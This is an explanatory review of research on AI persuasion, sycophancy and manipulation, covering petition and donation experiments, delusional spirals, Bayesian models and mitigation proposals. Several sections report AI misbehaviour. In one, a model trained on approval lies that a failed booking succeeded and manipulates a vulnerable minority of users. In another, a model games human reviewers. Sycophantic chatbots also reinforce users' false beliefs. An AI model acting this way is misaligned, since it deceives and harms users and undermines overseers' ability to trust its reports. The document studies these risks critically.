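The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that the AI won by saying more. It is less clear why saying more works. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, an AI that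 can send forty arguments has little need to predict which one will work.

### From opinions to actions and from minutes to months

A persuader usually wants people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

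Instructing the AI to provide information was among the best strategies for changing opinions about a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, raising signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine several techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how to act, at 21.2. Across conditions, the effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated. A correlation would be hard to detect, though, because the strategies' effects on signing spanned only 7.5 points. Still, the result fits the distinction between forming a belief and acting on it.

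The AI had a clearer advantage in raising donations. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve.

These effects mostly faded. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Changes in opinion lasted slightly better. Among 2,782 people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. A forecaster who fitted a model to people's answers straight after the conversation would therefore overstate the AI's later effect almost sevenfold. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained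 after one month.

A short-lived effect can still lead someone to sign a petition or donate. Repeated conversations might also make a change of opinion last, but these experiments didn't test that. They also paid people to take part, whereas a user who finds a chatbot's political arguments tedious can normally close the window.

### Learning to manipulate from approval

In Sabour's trial, researchers gave the assistants a harmful goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a system can also learn to manipulate when its only goal is approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down, and then trained it to make replies like the approved ones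 more likely and replies like the others less likely.

The model learned harmful behaviour in all four test settings within a few cycles. When a flight booking failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about errors. It encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and agreed with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.

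In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful replies. The model learned to give harmful replies to those users and sensible ones to nearly everyone else. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who use the mole adviser approve only of an honest warning, and the other two approve only of reassurance. Warning everyone earns 98 approvals, but reassuring those two and warning the other 98 earns all 100. Training therefore rewards the adviser for responding to any cue that distinguishes the two groups. The system learns an implicit model of its users that represents the differences between them that affect its score.

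The cues in the main experiment were easy to spot because the vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result also holds without these hints.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the truth) often did not change.

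These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The results show that ordinary-looking training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often commercial training does so. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code.

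*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines misalignment in language models that compete for audiences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that Shen and colleagues found short-term changes in people's beliefs after everyday advice conversations with agents that had hidden incentives. This is further evidence that such agents can influence real people, but it doesn't show that training on approval produces such agents.

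### How much a model of the individual adds

The political experiments suggest that general persuasive skill matters more than knowledge of the individual. Personal information added less than half a point, and human persuaders who said they relied on their partner's values, stories or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. A campaign that wants to shift average opinion would gain more from a better-trained chatbot than from personal data on every voter.

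However, the reward model is itself a human cognitive model, since it predicts how a listener's belief will change. It helped the open models mainly by predicting which replies persuade people in general. Better models of people can therefore make an AI more persuasive even without information about the person it is talking to. Li and Yin's altered explanations, which also came from a model fitted to many people's decisions, worked the same way.

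The test of personalisation was also narrow. Every chatbot could read the person's replies during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the added effect of a short file, and such a file contains much less than months of private conversations. Companies can already learn from long records. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model on platform logs to predict, from a user's last 150 interactions, whether they will like, share or comment on the next item. The model predicts engagement, not persuasion, but a system trained against such a model could pick up cues about individual users.

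A small average could also hide a large effect on a few people. If personal information added 20 points for 2% of listeners and nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what the 2025 experiments found. Those experiments don't show that this happened. In 2026, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which suggests that broad groups don't differ much. But a comparison by age or politics could easily miss the kind of vulnerable minority that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to identify.

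Knowledge of individuals may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to say. In the petition experiments, conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who already did. If purchases work the same way, an AI adviser whose owner sells skin scans might gain little by tailoring its argument to each user, and much more by finding users who already want a scan but haven't bought one.

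## False confidence from chatbots that agree

The persuaders in the last section all had a position to argue for. A chatbot with no position can also strengthen a false belief by being sycophantic, or agreeing with whatever the user says. Suppose the woman with the mole tells her adviser that the mole is probably nothing, and it replies that she knows her own skin best. She may feel surer that the mole is harmless, even though she has learned nothing about it.

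Sycophancy probably comes from training on people's ratings, since people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases. In 14.7% of cases, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. Newer models can be less sycophantic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model plays a user for 20 turns. GPT-5 flattered this user much less than GPT-4o did and pushed back more.

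### Reported delusions

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts both cases and reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 like them, and that press reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

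*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. A language model labeled the 391,562 messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared two statistical models of such conversations. The one in which user and chatbot influence each other fit the data much better than the one in which only the user influences the chatbot, so the chatbots probably influenced the users as well as echoing them.

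Moore's team had no logs from similar users who came to no harm, and sycophancy might be just as common in those users' chats. Some cases may also involve no validation. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports from the public. Raters found delusions in 102 of them and found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 59, so at least 43 reports of delusions had no recorded validation. The people reporting may have left it out, or something else may have caused the delusions.

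### One round of the model

Chandra's team asked whether sycophancy could produce false certainty by itself, even in a user who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
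2. The bot privately draws two facts, which could be two of the day's headlines. Since vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety. If they were dangerous, the chance would be 2/5.
3. The bot chooses a reply. With probability π, it is sycophantic and gives whichever reply best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
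4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A trusting user assumes that the bot always picks a fact at random. She therefore thinks a message pointing towards danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each such message multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each message pointing towards safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50% and gets twelve more messages on one side than on the other, her odds in favour of that side rise to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, a probability of just over 99%.

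The researchers call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1.

With an impartial bot, a trusting user spirals only through bad luck, with a probability of (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends. The rate rises with sycophancy and is clearly higher even when one reply in ten is sycophantic. If the bot can invent facts and every reply is sycophantic, half of all users spiral. The bot supports the view that vaccines are safe just as readily as the view that they are dangerous. But each time it agrees, the user becomes more likely to state the same opinion again, and the bot then supports it again.

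Inventing facts could mislead people even without sycophancy. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion. This bot caused some spirals, but the sycophantic bot caused more at every rate above zero.

### Why selected truths are enough

Making the bot report only true facts helps, but a trusting user still becomes confident in false beliefs more often as the bot gets more sycophantic.

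Even though vaccines are safe, each fact has a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way, so at least one of the two does in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can usually find something true to support her. It might mention a child's severe allergic reaction and leave out a study that found no link with autism. When she says that vaccines are safe, she gets a misleading fact only if both facts point the wrong way, which happens in 16% of rounds. If every reply is sycophantic and b is her belief that vaccines are dangerous, then:

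chance of a misleading message = 0.64 × b + 0.16 × (1 − b)

When a user's belief in the false claim is 50%, the chance that the chatbot's next reply is misleading is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. Once her belief passes about 71%, misleading replies become more likely than accurate ones. Three misleading replies in a row at the start would take her from 50% to 77%, past this threshold. With these settings, about 15% of trusting users would eventually become 99% sure of the false claim. If only half of the replies were sycophantic, the threshold would be about 92%, and about 6% of trusting users would become that sure.

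*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with different mathematics. When sycophantic feedback exceeds a critical level, a user's opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of which is delusional.

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the bot. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that friends, relatives and clinicians often introduce doubt where a chatbot would agree. Suppose that half of a fact-bound bot's replies are sycophantic, and that after each reply the user also hears one fact from a friend who doesn't select which facts to share. Even a user who was almost certain of the false claim would tend to drift back towards the truth. If every reply were sycophantic, one fact from the friend after each reply would not be enough. Real friends may have less influence, since a deluded person may distrust them or, like Torres,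 stop talking to them.

### Users who know about sycophancy

Another remedy is to warn people. The simulated informed user knows the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She first treats every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then learns about the bot and the vaccines at the same time.

Suppose a user suspects that a bot, which can invent facts, may be sycophantic. She tells it that vaccines are dangerous. If the bot agrees, her belief rises from 50% to only 53%, because a sycophantic bot would have agreed anyway. A trusting user's belief would rise to 60%. If the bot disagrees, her belief falls to 40%, just as a trusting user's would, because only an impartial bot would disagree.

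Informed users spiral far less often than trusting ones at every rate of sycophancy. With a bot that invents facts, their risk is clearly above the baseline for an impartial bot when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic. The risk declines once the rate reaches 60%, because users notice how often the bot agrees and stop learning from it. A bot can therefore influence informed users, just as the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion can influence a judge who knows his strategy.

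Bayes' rule limits this risk. If the informed user's assumptions about the bot are right on average, at least 99% of the claims she becomes 99% sure of must be true. Since she started at even odds, her chance of becoming that sure of a false claim is at most about 1%, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to the trusting user, because her model of the bot is wrong. Most of the danger in these simulations therefore comes from mistaken trust, and a warning that people believed and applied would remove most of it.

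Informed users spiral more often with the fact-bound bot than with the one that invents facts. The researchers suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot selects true facts. Another, simpler reason is that the fact-bound bot's agreement is real evidence. Even a bot that agrees whenever possible can find a true supporting fact in 84% of rounds if the user is right and in 64% if she is wrong. Her belief rises to 58% after the first agreement, compared with 53% for the bot that invents facts. Greater trust is sensible on average, but it leads her further astray when the facts happen to be misleading.

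Real users may not heed warnings about sycophancy. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but kept spiralling. In several studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. The team also argues that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

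### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths analyse a milder kind of sycophancy. Their user has some initial evidence, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how plausible she finds it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then makes up an example of the kind she would see if that hypothesis were true. She takes the example as independent evidence about the world and updates by Bayes' rule. They prove that, averaged over the hypotheses users might state and the examples they might then see:

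average of P(h | old evidence, new example) = P(h | old evidence)

Here h is any hypothesis, including the true one, so on average the conversation brings users no closer to the truth.

Suppose 100 users each give hypothesis A a 60% chance and hypothesis B a 40% chance. Examples are either red or blue. Three-quarters are red if A is true, and three-quarters are blue if B is true. On average, 60 users say A, and the chatbot shows red examples to 45 of them and blue examples to 15. The other 40 say B, and the chatbot shows red examples to 10 of them and blue examples to 30.

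| Example shown | Users | New belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 55 | 82% |
| Blue | 45 | 33% |

The average belief in A is still 60%, whichever hypothesis is true. If A were true and the chatbot drew its examples from the real world, 75 users would see red and 25 would see blue, and the average would rise to about 70%.

### Does the proof show that individuals become overconfident?

An unchanging average doesn't by itself show that anyone becomes overconfident, since it would also stay the same if nobody changed their mind. Batista and Griffiths argue separately that an individual becomes increasingly certain of her chosen hypothesis because she keeps getting samples from it. That argument assumes she tells the chatbot the same hypothesis every round, whereas in their proof about averages she picks again each round from her current beliefs.

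The conclusion mostly holds if she picks again each time. Each new example then appears with the probability she gives it. Any series of examples is therefore as likely as if someone had picked one hypothesis at the start, with probabilities set by her initial beliefs, and drawn every example from it. As long as the hypotheses predict different examples, she will end up nearly certain of one of them. In the red and blue case, 60% of users end up nearly certain of A and 40% nearly certain of B, whichever is true.

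The hypothesis she becomes certain of does change. Users who first say A have about a 70% chance of becoming certain of A and a 30% chance of becoming certain of B. Users therefore become falsely confident whether or not they are stubborn, though stubbornness partly determines whether they become certain of their first idea. A forecaster could predict that a chatbot like this would make the woman with the mole more certain without knowing whether she would become certain that it was harmless or malignant.

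### Looking for a rule about numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction by having 557 people play a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule. The real rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and got a new sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

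| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who wrongly guesses "goes up by two" can't discover the mistake from 8-10-12, even though it is a true example. A random sequence such as 40-6-12 reveals the mistake immediately. The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to fit the person's guess.

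The study compared the default chatbot with random examples, not with having no chatbot, so it doesn't show that the chatbot made people worse at the task than they would have been alone. Most of the gap in confidence arose because the random sequences sharply lowered people's confidence, while the default chatbot raised it by only 5 points. About 16% of people who saw random sequences also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. Counting all of that 16% as failures would lower the success rate with random sequences from 29.5% to about 25%, still far above the 5.9% with the default chatbot.

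Flattery doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to show. The rule was found by 11.8% of this group, twice the share with the default chatbot, though the numbers are small.

### An experiment that found the opposite

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how a sycophantic chatbot affects ordinary decisions. About 1,500 American adults each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, giving money to a stranger, or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before deciding.

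The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it tended to agree with people and flatter them in all 30 tasks. This was fairly typical, since all 54 other models that the researchers sent the same opening messages also gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The researchers found no clear increase in sycophancy since 2024.

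Talking with such a chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without the chatbot. The gap should have widened if the chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Three tasks had only two possible answers, and when the researchers replaced those choices with how certain people felt, the overall reduction fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

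They had also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields for predictions, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

In some conversations, the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic by telling it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap barely narrowed. But even this chatbot did not push people further apart than they would have been without a conversation.

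### Useful information in the replies

The most likely reason the gap narrowed is that the chatbot also told people things they had not considered. Suppose the woman with the mole is 60% sure she should skip the doctor. The adviser gives three arguments for skipping and two against, each strong enough to change her odds by a factor of 1.5. If all five are new to her, she ends up 69% sure. But if she had already thought of two of the arguments for skipping, those two shouldn't move her again, and she ends up at 50%. A mostly agreeable reply can therefore make someone less sure, because people tend to know the arguments for their own side already.

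Several results support this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. The gap narrowed less in tasks where the chatbot gave a larger share of supporting arguments, and this share predicted the effect better than flattery did. Extra thinking time is a less likely cause, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer.

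The same explanation fits the number game, in which the chatbot mainly contributed the next sequence. If it chose one to match the person's guess, the person missed seeing a sequence that might have shown the guess was wrong. In both experiments, the content of the replies seems to have mattered more than their tone, so a developer who removed the compliments without changing which arguments the chatbot chose might achieve very little.

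The vaccine simulations don't clearly conflict with the decision experiment either. If we treat each argument as one message to an undecided user, 62% support matches a fact-bound bot that is sycophantic in half of its replies. In that version of the model, trusting users who start undecided usually move towards the truth, and only about 6% ever become 99% sure of the false claim. The comparison is rough, since many of the 30 tasks have no true answer, but it shows that the same chatbot can help users on average and still lead a minority into serious error.

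### Conversation length

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot sent only four or five messages per conversation. In the vaccine model, a trusting user who starts at 50% and hears five agreeing messages in a row would reach 88%, so five messages are too few to make that user 99% sure. The effect did not change as people worked through their ten tasks, but each task was about something new. The experiment therefore can't show what happens after hundreds of messages about one belief.

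Real cases often involve much longer use. Among the 64 people who gave a figure in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, the median length of use was 12 months. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) suggests that length could matter because each unchallenged message makes it harder for the chatbot to step in later, when it would have to contradict a story it has helped to build. The paper distinguishes emotional validation from accepting the user's premises without challenge, and finds that only the second has a different link to safety in delusional conversations than in conversations about distress alone.

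However, long conversations may be a result of delusion as well as a cause. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest, and chatbot claims to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. They note that such messages could encourage people to keep talking or could result from long conversations.

A belief also needs time to become part of someone's life. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how this could happen. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to save mental effort, such as keeping passwords on a computer. In belief offloading, a person relies on an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set three conditions:

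- Uptake: the person holds the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote.
- Formation: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- Integration: the belief lasts, and keeps guiding the person in other situations.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and goes to the upmarket supermarket it suggests. After shopping there for months, she comes to see herself as part of a "posh" group that she would not otherwise have identified with. A three-minute conversation could meet the first two conditions, but a study would have to follow people for weeks to observe the third. In a delusional spiral, the original idea may be the user's own, but she has offloaded the job of checking it to the chatbot.

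### Choices and beliefs

The decision experiment measured what people chose, while the vaccine model and the number game are about how sure people are. Someone could make a more moderate choice and still feel surer of being right.

This explains only part of the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how sure they were that the best decision lay on the side they had chosen. Talking to the ordinary chatbot did not move the two groups further apart on this measure either. But people became more certain that their final answer was right, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. This seems reasonable, because their answers had also improved. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically clear. This is a mild form of the false confidence that the models predict.

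The topic may matter more than the type of measurement, because few people's identity depends much on a tax estimate. The researchers accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on beliefs tied to identity or ego. They cite a study by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes but openly sycophantic ones sometimes did. A patient who has decided that doctors can't be trusted may be more like these participants than like someone choosing between savings accounts.

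### Averages and rare severe cases

As with personalised arguments, an average could hide a large effect on a few people. If one user in 1,000 spirals, the decision experiment probably included one or two such people, and only for a few minutes at a time. Even if the chatbot had moved each of them three standard deviations further in the direction they were leaning, the average would have changed by only 0.003, far too little to notice beside an effect of 0.22.

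The case reports have the opposite limitation. Moore's participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and many came from a support group, so we can learn from their logs what a severe case looks like but not how common such cases are. We also can't tell how many of these people would have become deluded without a chatbot. Estimating that would take a long trial that randomly assigned people to more and less sycophantic versions of a chatbot. The trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to distinguish a rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000.

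## Limiting the use of human models for manipulation

Developers and regulators have to decide how chatbots may influence their users without waiting for a trial of 47,000 people. They can already limit what a system learns about people, what training rewards it for, what it may write, and what its owner may do with it.

### Building systems that know little about people

The most drastic proposal is to build AI systems without a model of human cognition. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant call for more work on advanced AI of this kind. Their main reason is that people have to check the system's work, and a system that can predict how they will respond may learn to please them instead of doing the work well.

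Their example is an AI that designs a city's transport network. Suppose 60 of every 100 designs it produces are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones. They approve 54 good designs and 8 bad ones, so an approved design has an 87% chance of being good. If the AI uses a model of the reviewers to make its bad designs look better, the reviewers might approve 90% of those too. An approved design would then have a 60% chance of being good, the same as an unreviewed design.

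Kumar and Garrabrant accept that removing the human model only reduces this problem. If developers keep altering a system until its designs pass review, they may still end up with one that fools the reviewers. But Kumar and Garrabrant think this process creates weaker pressure toward fooling reviewers than a system that considers its reviewers while searching for a design.

They also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's goal, a puzzle solver will fail at puzzles, but a system built around what people value might pursue the opposite. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn one into the other. The change can be as small as the difference between the two mole advisers, which shared a forecast and differed only in their scores.

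Limiting human models would make AI systems less useful. An adviser with no model of the woman could not tell that she had misunderstood its warning. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to specify a useful task without modelling people, and that even a transport problem contains information about the passengers. The limits could also make systems less safe by getting in the way of supervising how they reason as well as their results, since that feedback teaches a system a good deal about the people who give it.

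Language models make the proposal harder to carry out, because they learn about people from text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot.

Avoiding human models seems more practical for part of a system than for the whole. The part of the mole adviser that rates photographs requires information about moles but not about users. If developers trained it separately on biopsy results, an inspector would have less reason to fear that it had learned to give ratings that people would like. The part that explains the rating would still need other safeguards.

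### Penalising changes in what people want

If a system has to model people, developers can change what they reward it for. In the study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising a recommender for moving people's preferences away from a baseline that its designers trust:

penalty = value of a person's choices by their current wants − value of the same choices by the baseline wants

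The result can depend on the baseline. The woman with the mole at first values her doctor's monthly check at 2 and the adviser's paid scan at 1. Suppose that without the adviser, she would have heard about scans from friends and valued the scan at 3 and the check at 1 from the second month on. The adviser can praise the scans, which changes her wants in the same way, or praise the doctor, which keeps them as they were. The last two columns show the value of her choices, judged by her current wants, minus two-thirds of the penalty.

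| Over four months, the adviser praises | Value by current wants | Value by first wants | Value by the wants she would have developed alone | Score with first wants as baseline | Score with the wants she would have developed alone as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scans | 11 | 5 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| The doctor | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

If the baseline is what she wanted at first, the adviser scores higher by praising the doctor, which preserves a preference she would otherwise have dropped. It scores higher by praising the scans if the other baseline is used.

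Carroll and colleagues used both kinds of baseline. The second would ideally be how people's preferences develop when they can see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers substituted a recommender that shows random items. Random recommendations aren't neutral, because their effect depends on what is in the catalogue, and the simulated users' preferences drifted under them too.

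The table shows how the penalties changed the recommender trained for long-run engagement.

| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| At each moment | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalties reduced engagement by about 30%. They worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of the users, which a company could do before release. But training rewarded the recommender for all three scores, so the improvement in the last two shows only that penalties can change its behaviour, not that either baseline captures what is good for people.

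The strongest objection is that a penalty doesn't separate education from manipulation, and none of the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues later compared solved this problem. Calculating the penalty also requires a model that predicts how people's wants will change, so a developer who follows Kumar and Garrabrant's advice could not do it.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A developer could also reward a system for leaving people with accurate beliefs rather than for winning their approval. The chatbot that learned to tell a few users what they wanted to hear did so because training rewarded their approval. If training instead scored how accurate each user's beliefs were afterward, false reassurance would lower the system's score even with users who wanted it.

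Scoring an adviser on the accuracy of users' beliefs also requires a baseline for what is true. A biopsy eventually shows whether a mole was malignant, but until then the best available baseline may be the adviser's own estimate. If that estimate is too high, training will reward the adviser for convincing users of it. The developer also has to decide which beliefs count. An adviser scored only on what a user believes about her risk could leave her with a false idea of what the scans cost. A biopsy also can't settle whether removing a harmless mole is worth a scar.

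### Rules on honesty and disclosure

Rules about messages are easier to state than rules about wants, but they allow many kinds of influence. The table shows how two possible rules apply to examples from earlier sections, and whether each kind of influence would work on someone who knew about it.

| What the adviser does | Passes a ban on false statements | Passes a ban on misleading impressions | Works on someone who knows |
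|---|---|---|---|
| Displays 80% confidence when it is 60% confident | No | No | No |
| Mentions only the mole's irregular features | Yes | No | No |
| Flags 30 harmless moles along with 10 malignant ones, under a published policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users follow a strict threshold |
| Preselects the earliest appointment | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Praises scans truthfully until the woman prefers them | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

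A ban on misleading impressions blocks more manipulation than a narrower rule, but it is harder to apply because every reply leaves something out. An adviser that mentioned everything would bury its recommendation, and most users might stop reading after the first sentence. A narrower duty, such as stating how many features the adviser checked, could take little effort and still help.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested something close to an honesty rule. Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had a hidden goal, such as persuading people to put more money into a riskier fund, but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

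On public policy and finance, people who talked to this version changed their beliefs towards its goal more often than the control group did. In the finance task, they were also more willing to stake a bonus on their choice. On health supplements, the model did no better than the cards, and it was worse at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards.

The instruction not to deceive therefore still allowed considerable influence. It may not have prevented every false statement, and some of the effect could come from having a conversation instead of reading cards. A comparison with a neutral chatbot would help separate these explanations.

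Disclosure rules can also require companies to disclose the wrong thing. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), chatbots in the European Union have had to identify themselves as automated since 2 August 2026. Companies that ignore the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But participants in the finance and health studies knew they were using an AI platform and still didn't know what the model was meant to make them choose.

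### Testing for manipulation before release

Developers can measure a model's influence before releasing it to the public. In a third condition, Akbulut and colleagues explicitly told the model to use manipulative tactics. A language model checked the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when the model was given only a hidden goal.

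The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds about policy. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while vilifying other people was associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, but they suggest that a tester who only counted tactics could badly misjudge a model's influence.

A test that measures influence directly is more informative but much more expensive, because each new model has to be tested with thousands of participants. The results also don't carry over well between settings. The model tested had the most influence in finance and the least in health, and people in India differed significantly from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

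This makes it hard to set a threshold above which a developer should hold back a model. The same model might pass a test about supplements and fail one about investments. Google DeepMind had already published some of these results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The 2026 paper explains how to measure manipulation but doesn't set a level of influence that should stop a release.

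An even more serious problem is that a test can miss rare victims. Across nine studies with three conditions each, a typical group had about 375 people. If a model manipulated only 2% of users, as the chatbot trained on simulated therapy clients learned to do, each group would include seven or eight victims, probably too few to show up in an average. An audit of users' choices after the model's release, like the one George and colleagues proposed, might be more likely to find them.

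Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of work. Help Net Security reports that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address the risk of harmful manipulation. The European Commission's AI Office can demand their documents, run its own evaluations and order changes. But its capacity is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

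### Showing users what a system infers about them

Users could do some of the checking themselves if they could see how the system models them. Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during the conversation. Each estimate comes from a probe, a small program that calculates a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal numbers and converts it into a probability. The researchers trained the probes on conversations that language models wrote while playing users with known traits.

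A user can also correct a guess. The dashboard then shifts the chatbot's internal numbers in the direction associated with the new trait, and the chatbot answers again. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before. When one participant made the same change, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

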